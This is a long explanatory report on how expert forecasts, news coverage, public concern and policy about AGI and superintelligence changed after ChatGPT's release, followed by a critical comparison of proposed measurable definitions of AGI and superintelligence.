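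Hinton told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but "soon may be", as Fortune (2023) reported. The network behind ChatGPT has at most about a trillion connections, far fewer than a human brain, yet he said that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He concluded that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain does.

GPT-4 had also learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which could explain its knowledge without a better algorithm. Hinton answered that a trained system like GPT-4 can learn new things very quickly, according to Fortune (2023). That supports his case, but it compares a trained network with a person and leaves out how much training the network needed. By June 2026, he expected AI to outdo the best mathematicians within a decade and thought it might match Einstein within about twenty years, Fortune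 (2026) reports.

Bengio is the best example of an expert whose expectations ChatGPT itself changed. He told *Time* that he had a "visceral" reaction to it, and he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust to how soon AI might surpass people. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (April 2025), he again said that ChatGPT made him realise progress was faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. He recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that before ChatGPT, his field's results had seemed so far from human abilities that he gave little thought to how people might misuse them.

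PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, gives Bengio's 90% range as 2028 to 2043 and Hinton's range as 2028 to 2053 on its page *Timelines to AGI*. The page covers both AGI and superintelligence but does not specify which one these ranges refer to.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had been further from the mainstream than either of them, expecting anything even remotely like a human mind to take hundreds of years. In a 2023 interview quoted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, he said that supposedly unreachable goals had been "toppling" at an accelerating pace, including translation, poetry and answering difficult questions. He compared his feelings to the terror of an oncoming tsunami. He described a series of surprises rather than a single turning point, and he gave no new date in the quoted passage.

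These three researchers are poor evidence about experts in general. Journalists report on famous researchers who change their minds and rarely on those who don't. All three also described their earlier views from memory, whereas the AI Impacts respondents recorded theirs at the time.

### Forecasters who barely moved

Some forecasters did not change their views much because they already expected AGI soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave this reason in a Metaculus discussion from that period. A highly ranked Metaculus user thought the site's community had been "wildly out of line" with progress before its forecast fell in 2022, and might still be.

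An unimpressed commenter, replying to a copy of Leong's post on another forum, predicted that there would be no AGI within ten years, only an AI bubble as companies found new uses for the technology. Some tournament teams had raised similar doubts before the release, and one pointed out that people in the field had been making optimistic predictions for about 75 years.

A forecaster who relies on that long history has little reason to react to any single product. Some of Samotsvety's members still gave weight to Laplace's law, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens within the next m years is

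1 − (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If the count starts in 1956, when AI research got its name, there had been 66 years without AGI by 2022. The chance of AGI within the next twenty years was then 1 − 67/87, or 23.0%. A year later it was 1 − 68/88, or 22.7%. The forecast fell slightly because the rule counts the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as one more year without AGI. This protects a forecaster from hype, but no evidence short of AGI itself could ever raise the estimate.

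### What caused the shift

One explanation is that experts learned something new about what AI could do. If so, the people who followed research most closely should have changed their forecasts first, when the results came out, and reacted less to ChatGPT, which was built on known methods. The Metaculus forecast fits this well, since it moved earlier in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release. One user explained at the time that Google's PaLM had removed uncertainty by confirming that larger models kept getting better. Another wrote that Google could now turn money into smarter AI almost automatically.

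Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts also support this. He and the professional forecasters he commissioned had badly underestimated progress up to June 2022. He then made new predictions for July 2023, and the newsletter Planned Obsolescence reports that the results fell near the middle of his ranges, at the 41st percentile for competition mathematics and the 66th for the 57-subject exam. Someone who had adjusted their expectations after the spring 2022 results would not have been surprised by the following year's scores. But Planned Obsolescence also reports that many academics who had already used ChatGPT were still surprised by how well GPT-4 could program and reason, so for them GPT-4 was new evidence.

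A second possibility is that ChatGPT showed a wider group what a few insiders already knew. If so, forecasts should have changed late among people who had not been paying attention, and this explanation fits the AI Impacts surveys best. Even AI researchers could be outsiders, since a specialist in robot arms or medical images may never have used a large language model before December 2022. The poker forecast shows how much respondents could miss in their own field, and only 7.6% of them said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. A commenter on Leong's post made the same point about himself and others. He wrote that news about AGI had sounded as breathless as the promotion of cryptocurrency scams, and that only direct access could show that GPT-4 worked.

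Forecasters may also have influenced one another. Kokotajlo observed that people often change their forecasts around dramatic events because the events prompt them to revisit the question and talk about it, even if they learn little from the events themselves. In its written argument, for example, one tournament team supported an early date by citing Ajeya Cotra's revised forecast, the fall on Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey, and suggested deferring somewhat to people who had thought hard about the subject. Anyone who counted these three sources as independent evidence would have been too confident. The team also repeated the misleading claim that the survey's timeline had become eight years shorter since 2016.

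Social influence should pull opinions closer together, but that doesn't seem to have happened among the researchers. Grace and colleagues attribute the narrower band around their 2023 average to the larger sample, not to respondents converging. General excitement would probably also have raised the researchers' estimate of the chance of vastly superhuman machines soon after high-level machine intelligence, but that estimate stayed the same. Social influence may have affected when researchers reconsidered their forecasts, but there is little sign that it determined their answers.

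The dates therefore suggest that new research results changed the forecasts of people who were following the field closely in spring 2022, and that most other researchers caught up once they could try the technology themselves. ChatGPT was the first system that made this easy, and it clearly triggered Bengio's change of view. But GPT-4, a stronger model, came out only three and a half months later, so researchers might have given much the same answers in October 2023 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

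## How press coverage, public opinion and politics moved after the release

Public attention to AI and worry about it rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. Major news sites published about six times as many articles on AI in the following six months, and the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about it rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by August 2023. It is much harder to tell whether people also came to expect superintelligence sooner, because the main survey on the subject first included that question in mid-2023.

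### News coverage

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage in the six months before the release with the six months after. They used Google to search 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and *The Times of India*. After they removed duplicates and pages whose text did not mention AI, 5,846 articles remained. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842. They describe this as a tenfold increase in their abstract, but the averages show a 6.4-fold increase. Mentions of AI in the typical article also rose from 8.8 to 11.8, so AI was probably the main subject more often.

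The true increase may be somewhat smaller, because Google seems to favour recent pages and the search may have missed older articles. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles predated the release.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission and Parliament, avoids this problem by using a system that collects news continuously. It counted 293,729 mainstream media articles on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images, from January 2022 to July 2025. Fewer than 1,000 appeared each month throughout 2022, and about twelve times as many appeared in June 2023. This increase probably overstates the growth of AI news as a whole, since few journalists wrote about "generative AI" before ChatGPT. By March 2025 the monthly number had nearly halved, although the technology was still improving.

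Ryazanov and colleagues also examined how the articles covered danger. Their software labelled the kinds of situation in each sentence about AI. For example, it labelled a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images as a "warning". Danger-related labels appeared in 37.7% of articles before the release and 44.8% after it. Longer articles have more chances to contain such a label, which could explain part of the rise. But danger-related labels also grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels, which article length can't explain, and the share for warnings tripled.

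Two people then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. Before the release, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them (35% by one reader's count, 31% by the other's). In others, AI helped against a danger, or the risk was unclear. After the release, AI was the source in about two-thirds (64% and 67.5%). Much of the increase came from specific misuses such as fraud, but vague references to AI as a threat also roughly doubled. The later period also included the release of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of this change.

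Coverage of AI's dangers was not usually about superintelligence. Ryazanov and colleagues found that about 1.9% of AI articles in both periods mentioned AGI, a category that included talk of superintelligence. AI coverage grew so much overall that the number of these articles still rose from 15 to 100, and someone who read news at random would have seen the subject nearly seven times as often.

Coverage of generative AI was still mostly favourable. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues used software to classify the tone of each article, and found that positive articles outnumbered neutral and negative ones throughout the period. Under 30% of articles were negative. Many of the positive headlines were about start-ups that had raised money or won awards, which helps explain why coverage was mostly positive even as warnings became more frequent. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*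 describes a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*, which found their reporting more critical than people had assumed, despite some fascination with ChatGPT.

Larger thematic studies also suggest that journalists wrote mainly about existing technology. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* covers 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after the release. The main themes were education, professional work, governance, and social and cultural inclusion. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) identifies six narratives in English and Spanish news from 2019 to 2024. One sets AI against humans, but the others include business, surveillance and the politics of data.

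### Searches and social media

Google reports only how popular a search term is relative to other terms or times, so Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, compared AI with familiar subjects. For most of the previous decade, people around the world had searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. By February 2023, searches for AI had roughly tripled in less than a year and were about as common as searches for birds.

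Interest in advanced AI grew less clearly. Stewart found that searches for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had roughly quadrupled in two years, but only to about the level of searches for colonising the Moon. He could not see a clear jump after ChatGPT's release. Someone who wanted help with an essay could search for ChatGPT without having any reason to look up alignment.

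Attention to AI in general also increased on Twitter. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that the weekly number of tweets about AI was steady until around December 2022 and then rose rapidly. Apart from the names of AI tools, the words most typical of the later tweets included "memecoins" and "binance", a cryptocurrency exchange. Some of the increase therefore came from people promoting or discussing cryptocurrency, so the number of tweets is a poor guide to what the public thought about AI.

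There is less evidence on searches for AGI and superintelligence themselves. Exploding Topics, a company that tracks and sells keyword data, first identified AGI as a growing search topic on 3 April 2023, about three weeks after GPT-4's release (*Artificial general intelligence*). It did the same for "AI superintelligence" almost two years later, on 20 March 2025 (*Ai superintelligence*). These dates are only a rough guide to when interest grew.

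Recent searches for superintelligence are even harder to interpret. *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reports that American searches for "super intelligence" tripled after President Trump adopted it as a new name for all AI. Many of the people searching may have been curious about the name rather than about machines that surpass humans.

### Concern about AI

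Polls can measure whether people have heard of AI, whether they worry about it, and when they expect superintelligence. These are separate questions. One person may worry about AI in job interviews without having thought about superintelligence, and another may expect superintelligence within a decade and look forward to it.

Most Americans had heard of AI before ChatGPT. In August 2023, Pew Research Center found that nine in ten US adults had heard at least a little about it. A third had heard a lot, up seven points since December 2022. The share who were worried rose 14 points over the same period. The table shows how Americans said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, according to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

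| | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do, so it isn't strictly comparable with the later ones. The December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, when most people had not tried it. Concern was almost the same as in 2021, so the release had little immediate effect. Concern rose over the next eight months, while the public also heard about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, GPT-4 and the first widely publicised warnings of human extinction.

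Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of people who were mainly concerned about AI rose by 14 points. The share with mixed feelings fell by ten points and the share who were mainly excited fell by five, so most of the newly concerned had probably been ambivalent before. News and conversation seem a more likely cause of the rise than personal use of ChatGPT. Only 18% of adults said in 2023 that they had ever used it, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and overall concern hardly changed as that share rose to 44% over the next three years.

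The overall share of U.S. adults who are mainly concerned about AI has been level since 2023, but concern has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Jobs may be part of the reason for the rise among the young. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

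Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries, so the American figures don't represent world opinion. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries in which the median share of mainly concerned adults was 34%. The share was about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece.

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to possible digital minds, runs a separate American survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) describe one round in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 responses in total. The institute's summary, *Public opinion on AI safety*, reports that Americans were significantly more concerned about AI in 2023 than before ChatGPT, and more likely to expect harm from it. Only 23% trusted AI companies. AIMS confirms Pew's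 result with different questions, but it can't show when opinions changed between 2021 and 2023 because it ran no round in 2022.

Pew Research Center found that by early 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. People who thought it was advancing too quickly didn't necessarily expect it to surpass humans. They could, for example, have been worried that AI was changing schools faster than teachers could adapt.

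### When the public expects superintelligence

*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the second AIMS round of 2023, which ran from May to July and asked when advanced AI would arrive. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives the median answers as two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. That would put AGI in 2025 and superintelligence in 2028. These medians exclude people who answered "never", so the median for the whole public would be later.

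Even so, the public's dates are very early compared with those of AI researchers. In October 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, a lower standard than superintelligence, would arrive by 2047. The typical member of the public who expected superintelligence at all thought it would arrive in 2028, 19 years earlier. Metaculus forecasters were closer to the public on AGI. In spring 2023, their median date for the easier of the site's AGI questions was January 2026.

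The public's answers are hard to interpret as forecasts of carefully defined systems. The median respondent expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although most definitions make the two nearly the same. Respondents also expected superintelligence in the same year as human-level AI. They may have expected extremely fast progress after that point, or seen little difference between the terms. Someone who considers ChatGPT already quite general could reasonably say that AGI is two years away and mean something much weaker than an AI researcher would.

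*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a poll published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In it, 49% of American adults expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. These waiting times were almost the same as in 2023, though more than two years had passed. If people had kept to the dates they expected then, the typical wait for superintelligence would have fallen to less than three years.

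The two polls can't show that the public postponed its forecast, because they used different terms and AIMS excluded people who answered "never". The Future of Life Institute's typical date would probably have been earlier if it had excluded them too. But the similar waiting times fit Alexander's suggestion that many AI researchers give much the same number of years whenever somebody asks.

Neither poll shows how ChatGPT changed these expectations. The closest comparison comes from AIMS, which asked about sentient AI (AI that can have feelings) before and after the release. In 2023 the median estimate was that it would arrive in five years, a shorter wait than in 2021, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*. This suggests that people came to expect advanced AI sooner, but a superintelligence need not be sentient. ChatGPT's conversational manner might also have changed people's views about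 machine feelings more than about machine ability.

### Two open letters and a summit

Politicians started to discuss extreme risks from AI much more openly in 2023. On 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, as quoted in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025). It also raised the question of whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outsmart and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation.

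The limit was therefore GPT-4, an existing product well below superintelligence. This let the signatories avoid defining superintelligence, but the letter did not explain how to decide whether a new model was "more powerful than GPT-4" if, for example, it was better at mathematics and worse at writing. No major developer announced a pause.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a much shorter statement. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reproduces the statement, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

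The statement named no level of AI and proposed no policy. People could sign it whether they feared a superintelligence escaping human control or terrorists using a much weaker system to design a virus. The signatures showed that many prominent people took the risk of extinction from AI seriously, but not that they expected superintelligence or agreed on when it might arrive.

On 1 and 2 November the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there. They recognised a potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable AI models, whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also listed bias and privacy among the problems to address.

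The declaration concerned "frontier" AI, which it defined mainly as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The frontier therefore moves whenever somebody releases a better model, and a frontier model may be far less capable than a human expert. The governments acknowledged that people might fail to control such systems or make them follow human intentions, but they made no commitment about superintelligence, which the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence addressed much more directly.

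### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

The pause letter immediately drew criticism from researchers who study the harms of existing AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes a reply by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the DAIR Institute, and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that the harms of AI were already present and came from the people and companies deploying it. They pointed to exploited workers, companies that took other people's data, and the concentration of power. In their view, focusing on imagined future minds drew attention away from these problems and made the companies less accountable.

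A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", argued that if governments believe AI may become all-powerful, they will want their own country to develop it first, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that the focus on extinction let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, while people who had lost a job or a loan because of a faulty algorithm had little chance to take part.

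The companies may well gain when their products are described as potentially superhuman, since investors pay more for a technology that could transform the world. But this doesn't show whether the risk is real, just as a flood-barrier maker's profit from flood warnings doesn't show whether a flood is coming. Commercial interest also explains some warnings better than others. Heads of AI companies signed the extinction statement, which made no specific demands of them, whereas the pause letter called on their companies to stop training stronger models.

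When the Center for AI Safety published its statement, its director, Dan Hendrycks, answered the claim about distraction. He said that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. Societies plainly can do this, but the critics were describing what people actually do when a dramatic risk competes with a familiar one, which experiments can test.

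In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms such as bias or job losses. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits, then reported how much various risks from AI concerned them. If one concern displaces the other, participants who read the catastrophic headlines should have worried less about present harms.

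Headlines about catastrophic AI risks increased participants' concern about those risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument that catastrophic risks distract people from immediate harms, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks.

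The experiments don't settle what happens over months of news coverage, or inside institutions. A survey participant can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, so discussing extinction leaves less time for discussing hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open how institutions set their agendas and distribute funding. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

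Newspaper opinion pages offer some evidence on public debate, because editors have limited space. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 opinion articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three of the researchers read these 74 and judged that the main argument concerned a short-term risk in 31, a long-term or existential risk in 11, and no risk in 32. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term ones.

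That is the opposite of what one would expect if coverage of extinction had crowded out coverage of present harms, although articles about present harms might have increased even more without it. The sample is also small. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles about long-term risk, and none of the computer scientists wrote any. One of the computer scientists, Moa Johansson, was a co-author of the study and had helped write an article whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Other members of the team classified her articles to avoid a conflict of interest.

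Swedish politicians who wrote about AI never made long-term risk their main argument, and most of their articles were not about risk at all. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024, four months after the Bletchley summit, and Bruinsma and colleagues describe it as focused on how people may use AI tools. Talk of extinction clearly had not stopped the EU from regulating present uses, but the Act is weak evidence about how lawmakers chose their priorities after ChatGPT, because the European Commission had proposed it in 2021.

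## Research definitions with measurable thresholds, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 onwards, researchers published definitions of AGI and superintelligence with thresholds that could, at least in principle, be checked. These definitions are more precise than phrases like "much smarter than the best human brains", but they conflict. For example, a system that beat every living person in nine of ten areas of thinking and was slightly below average in the tenth would be a superintelligence under one definition but not even AGI under another.

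Vague thresholds matter more as the forecast dates get closer. The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. In 2020, a five-year gap between AI meeting one definition of AGI and meeting another would have been about an eighth of the expected wait, small enough for a forecaster to reasonably ignore. By 2026, the same gap would have been most of the wait. AI systems had also become good enough to meet some definitions and fail others, so people could look at the same product and disagree about whether AGI already existed.

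### The "Levels of AGI" grid

The table shows the six performance levels of the grid that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, with some of the examples they gave at the time.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
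| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of 2023 had reached the competent level in writing short essays and simple code but were still at the emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore called ChatGPT an "emerging AGI". The same "most tasks" rule applies at the top of the grid, where superintelligence means outperforming everyone at most cognitive tasks. That standard is lower than Bostrom's "virtually all" and far lower than Good's.

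Morris and colleagues require a general system to learn new skills and to recognise when it should ask a person for help. The system does not have to be in use, because they wanted to keep legal and social obstacles out of a definition of ability. If a system could do an accountant's job but the law required a human accountant, the job would still count as something the system can do.

The grid does not include a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues concede that their placements are approximate and that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tests. The top level is also hard to verify because nobody can test every human. If a machine beat 1,000 randomly chosen adults in a country with 50 million adults, about 50,000 people would still be expected to do better than the best person in that sample.

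A later Google DeepMind paper starts to supply the missing tests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They propose giving people and machines the same private tests under the same conditions and reporting what percentage of the people the machine outperforms in each faculty. The human sample should represent adults who have finished secondary school.

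Under this scheme, a system below the human median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses", however strong its average, and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten does at least as well as half the sample in each. Burnell and colleagues also describe a stronger profile, at the 99th percentile in all ten. They prefer this threshold to beating the best person in the sample because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They don't say which profile would count as superintelligence. They also report that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so nobody could have drawn up a complete profile of any system in early 2026.

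### Beating tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026). They equate their AGI, which performs like the median human, with the grid's "competent" level. That level is harder to reach because the grid compares systems with skilled adults. In programming, for example, a system has to match the median programmer, whereas the median person can't program at all.

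Genewein and colleagues count a system as a superintelligence only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural knowledge of 2010. They compare such a group to a research field or a large corporation. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work, and the system, working ten times as fast, would have to do better within one year.

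The definition compares the machine with a group because a single AI system may run as millions of copies at once, which makes it unclear whether it should be compared with a person or a company. If the machine can beat any group, that question no longer matters. A group can also give the problem to its best member, so the machine must outperform that person working alone as well as the group working together.

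Without the 2010 limit, the experts could use current chatbots, and every improvement in AI would raise the human standard it is measured against. Genewein and colleagues say ten years would not be long enough for the 2010 experts to build a superintelligence and have it do the work.

No one can run this comparison as an experiment, because it would require assembling 20,000 experts and taking away everything invented since 2010. For some problems, the historical record is a rough substitute. If a field has worked on a question for decades without success and a machine answers it in a week, the machine has met the standard for that question, even though the field had better tools than the definition allows. AI has produced results of this kind in mathematics. But few tasks have such a record. No one knows how well 20,000 experts could plan a school's timetable or console a grieving friend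 after ten years of preparation, so the definition is much easier to apply to famous open problems than to ordinary work.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative based on "human obsolescence", under which a system is a superintelligence if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. For example, if people alone score 40 on some scale, the machine alone scores 90, and the machine with human help scores 94, the machine is far ahead of people but fails the test because their help still raises its score.

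They rejected the idea for two reasons. It sets a higher standard, perhaps much higher, because people who use AI might keep contributing long after AI had overtaken them. The name could also mislead, because even people who could add nothing to a machine's thinking would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile, and so would be far from obsolete. These objections are fair, but researchers could test the rejected version directly by giving the same tasks to a system with and without human partners, instead of having to imagine the experts of 2010.

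A system that matched human experts at almost everything but never beat them would fall well short of the chosen definition, yet it would exceed any individual, since nobody is an expert at everything. Genewein and colleagues say such a system would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. They accept these rough boundaries because they think of intelligence as a continuum, for which they borrow the Legg-Hutter measure.

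### Margin and coverage

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to replace "far surpasses" with a formula. His scale runs from fixed automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5. The tests are grouped into families, such as programming tasks or negotiation tasks, and each task gives a quality score between 0 and 1. In every family, the machine competes with a team of experts under the same conditions.

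For a family F with n tasks, the machine's margin is

m(F) = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n).

Here q_A is the machine's average score, q_H is the experts' average score, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between them from task to task. The machine is superhuman in that family if m(F) is at least some threshold that the testers publish beforehand, for example 2. Coverage is then the share of families in which it is superhuman:

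Γ = (number of families with m(F) ≥ 2) / (total number of families).

Superintelligence requires coverage of at least 0.95.

Because its denominator is a standard error, the margin measures how certain the testers can be that the machine is ahead at all, rather than how far ahead it is. Three invented results show the difference.

| Family | Average lead | Standard deviation | Tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
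| Translation | 0.01 | 0.04 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Negotiation | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Negotiation, longer test | 0.10 | 0.40 | 100 | 2.5 |

The machine passes in translation because it is consistently better than the experts, though only barely. It fails in negotiation, where its lead is ten times as large, until the testers add 75 more tasks and it passes without having improved. Any real advantage counts as "superhuman" if there are enough tasks. The formula can therefore show whether a machine surpasses experts, which is useful, but not whether it *far* surpasses them.

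Chojecki also requires the margin to reach the threshold in every family, which raises the required coverage from 0.95 to 1. He acknowledges this and says he keeps 0.95 as a reminder, but he later treats 95% of families as enough when he proves that a system will reach level 5. The difference matters if human experts already have a perfect score of 1 on every task in a family. A machine could only tie with them, so under the strict reading a single such family would rule out superintelligence forever. A test designer could avoid this by leaving easy families out.

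Passing on every family is the first of six conditions. The system must also do well at coordinating many agents and at estimating probabilities, beat its competitors on cost, keep acquiring new tools and improving itself, and be far above the level required for full AGI. Its rate of self-improvement must hold steady or rise in at least 80% of families. A system that surpassed every expert team at everything but couldn't modify itself would therefore not qualify. Good derived self-improvement from his definition, whereas Chojecki makes it a requirement.

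He also proves, under strong assumptions, that a level 3 system, which he calls "baby AGI", will reach level 5 after using a finite amount of resources. One assumption is that wherever the machine's margin is below the threshold, it grows by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources. If a margin starts at 0.5 and grows by at least 0.1 per unit, it must reach 2 within 15 units. This assumption rules out diminishing returns, as Chalmers's proportionality thesis did for the intelligence explosion, so the theorem gives no independent reason to expect superintelligence to follow AGI.

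*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a follow-up paper on the same scale, scores each family by the system's worst result across several sets of tests. This makes it harder to pass a system by choosing a convenient test, but it makes the score depend on the worst-designed one.

### The ten-domain AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with tasks adapted from tests that psychologists give to people. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across many people. The paper leaves out physical abilities and gives ten cognitive domains 10 points each, and a system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

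| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

No model from 2026 seems to have a published score. The project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, gives the same two totals, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original domain scores in November. The score of 57 points is therefore for a model from 2025, and the best systems of December 2026 would probably score well above it.

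GPT-5's scores were "jagged", with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The memory storage tasks are easy for people, such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day or what a friend said yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. They warn that the total score can mislead, because a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

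The total can also mislead forecasters. It rose by 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in about two years. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 100 in 2028, but the memory storage score was zero both times, so the same method never brings it to 10. Two models are far too few for either forecast, and extrapolating the total also assumes that progress in the easy domains will carry over to the hard one.

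Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the ten domains equally, to reward breadth, and they admit that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 44%. Changing the averaging method has a larger effect. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalises uneven profiles and lowers GPT-5's score to about 24%. A geometric mean, which Chojecki uses for his overall index, would give GPT-5 zero, because it multiplies the domain scores together and one of them is zero.

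*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes a way to judge claims about AGI and finds this score partly protected against manipulation, because its domains come from a theory of human abilities that AI developers can't rewrite after seeing their results. But whoever applies the score still decides how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the domains and what memory the machine may use. It is also unclear whether doing a task when prompted is enough.

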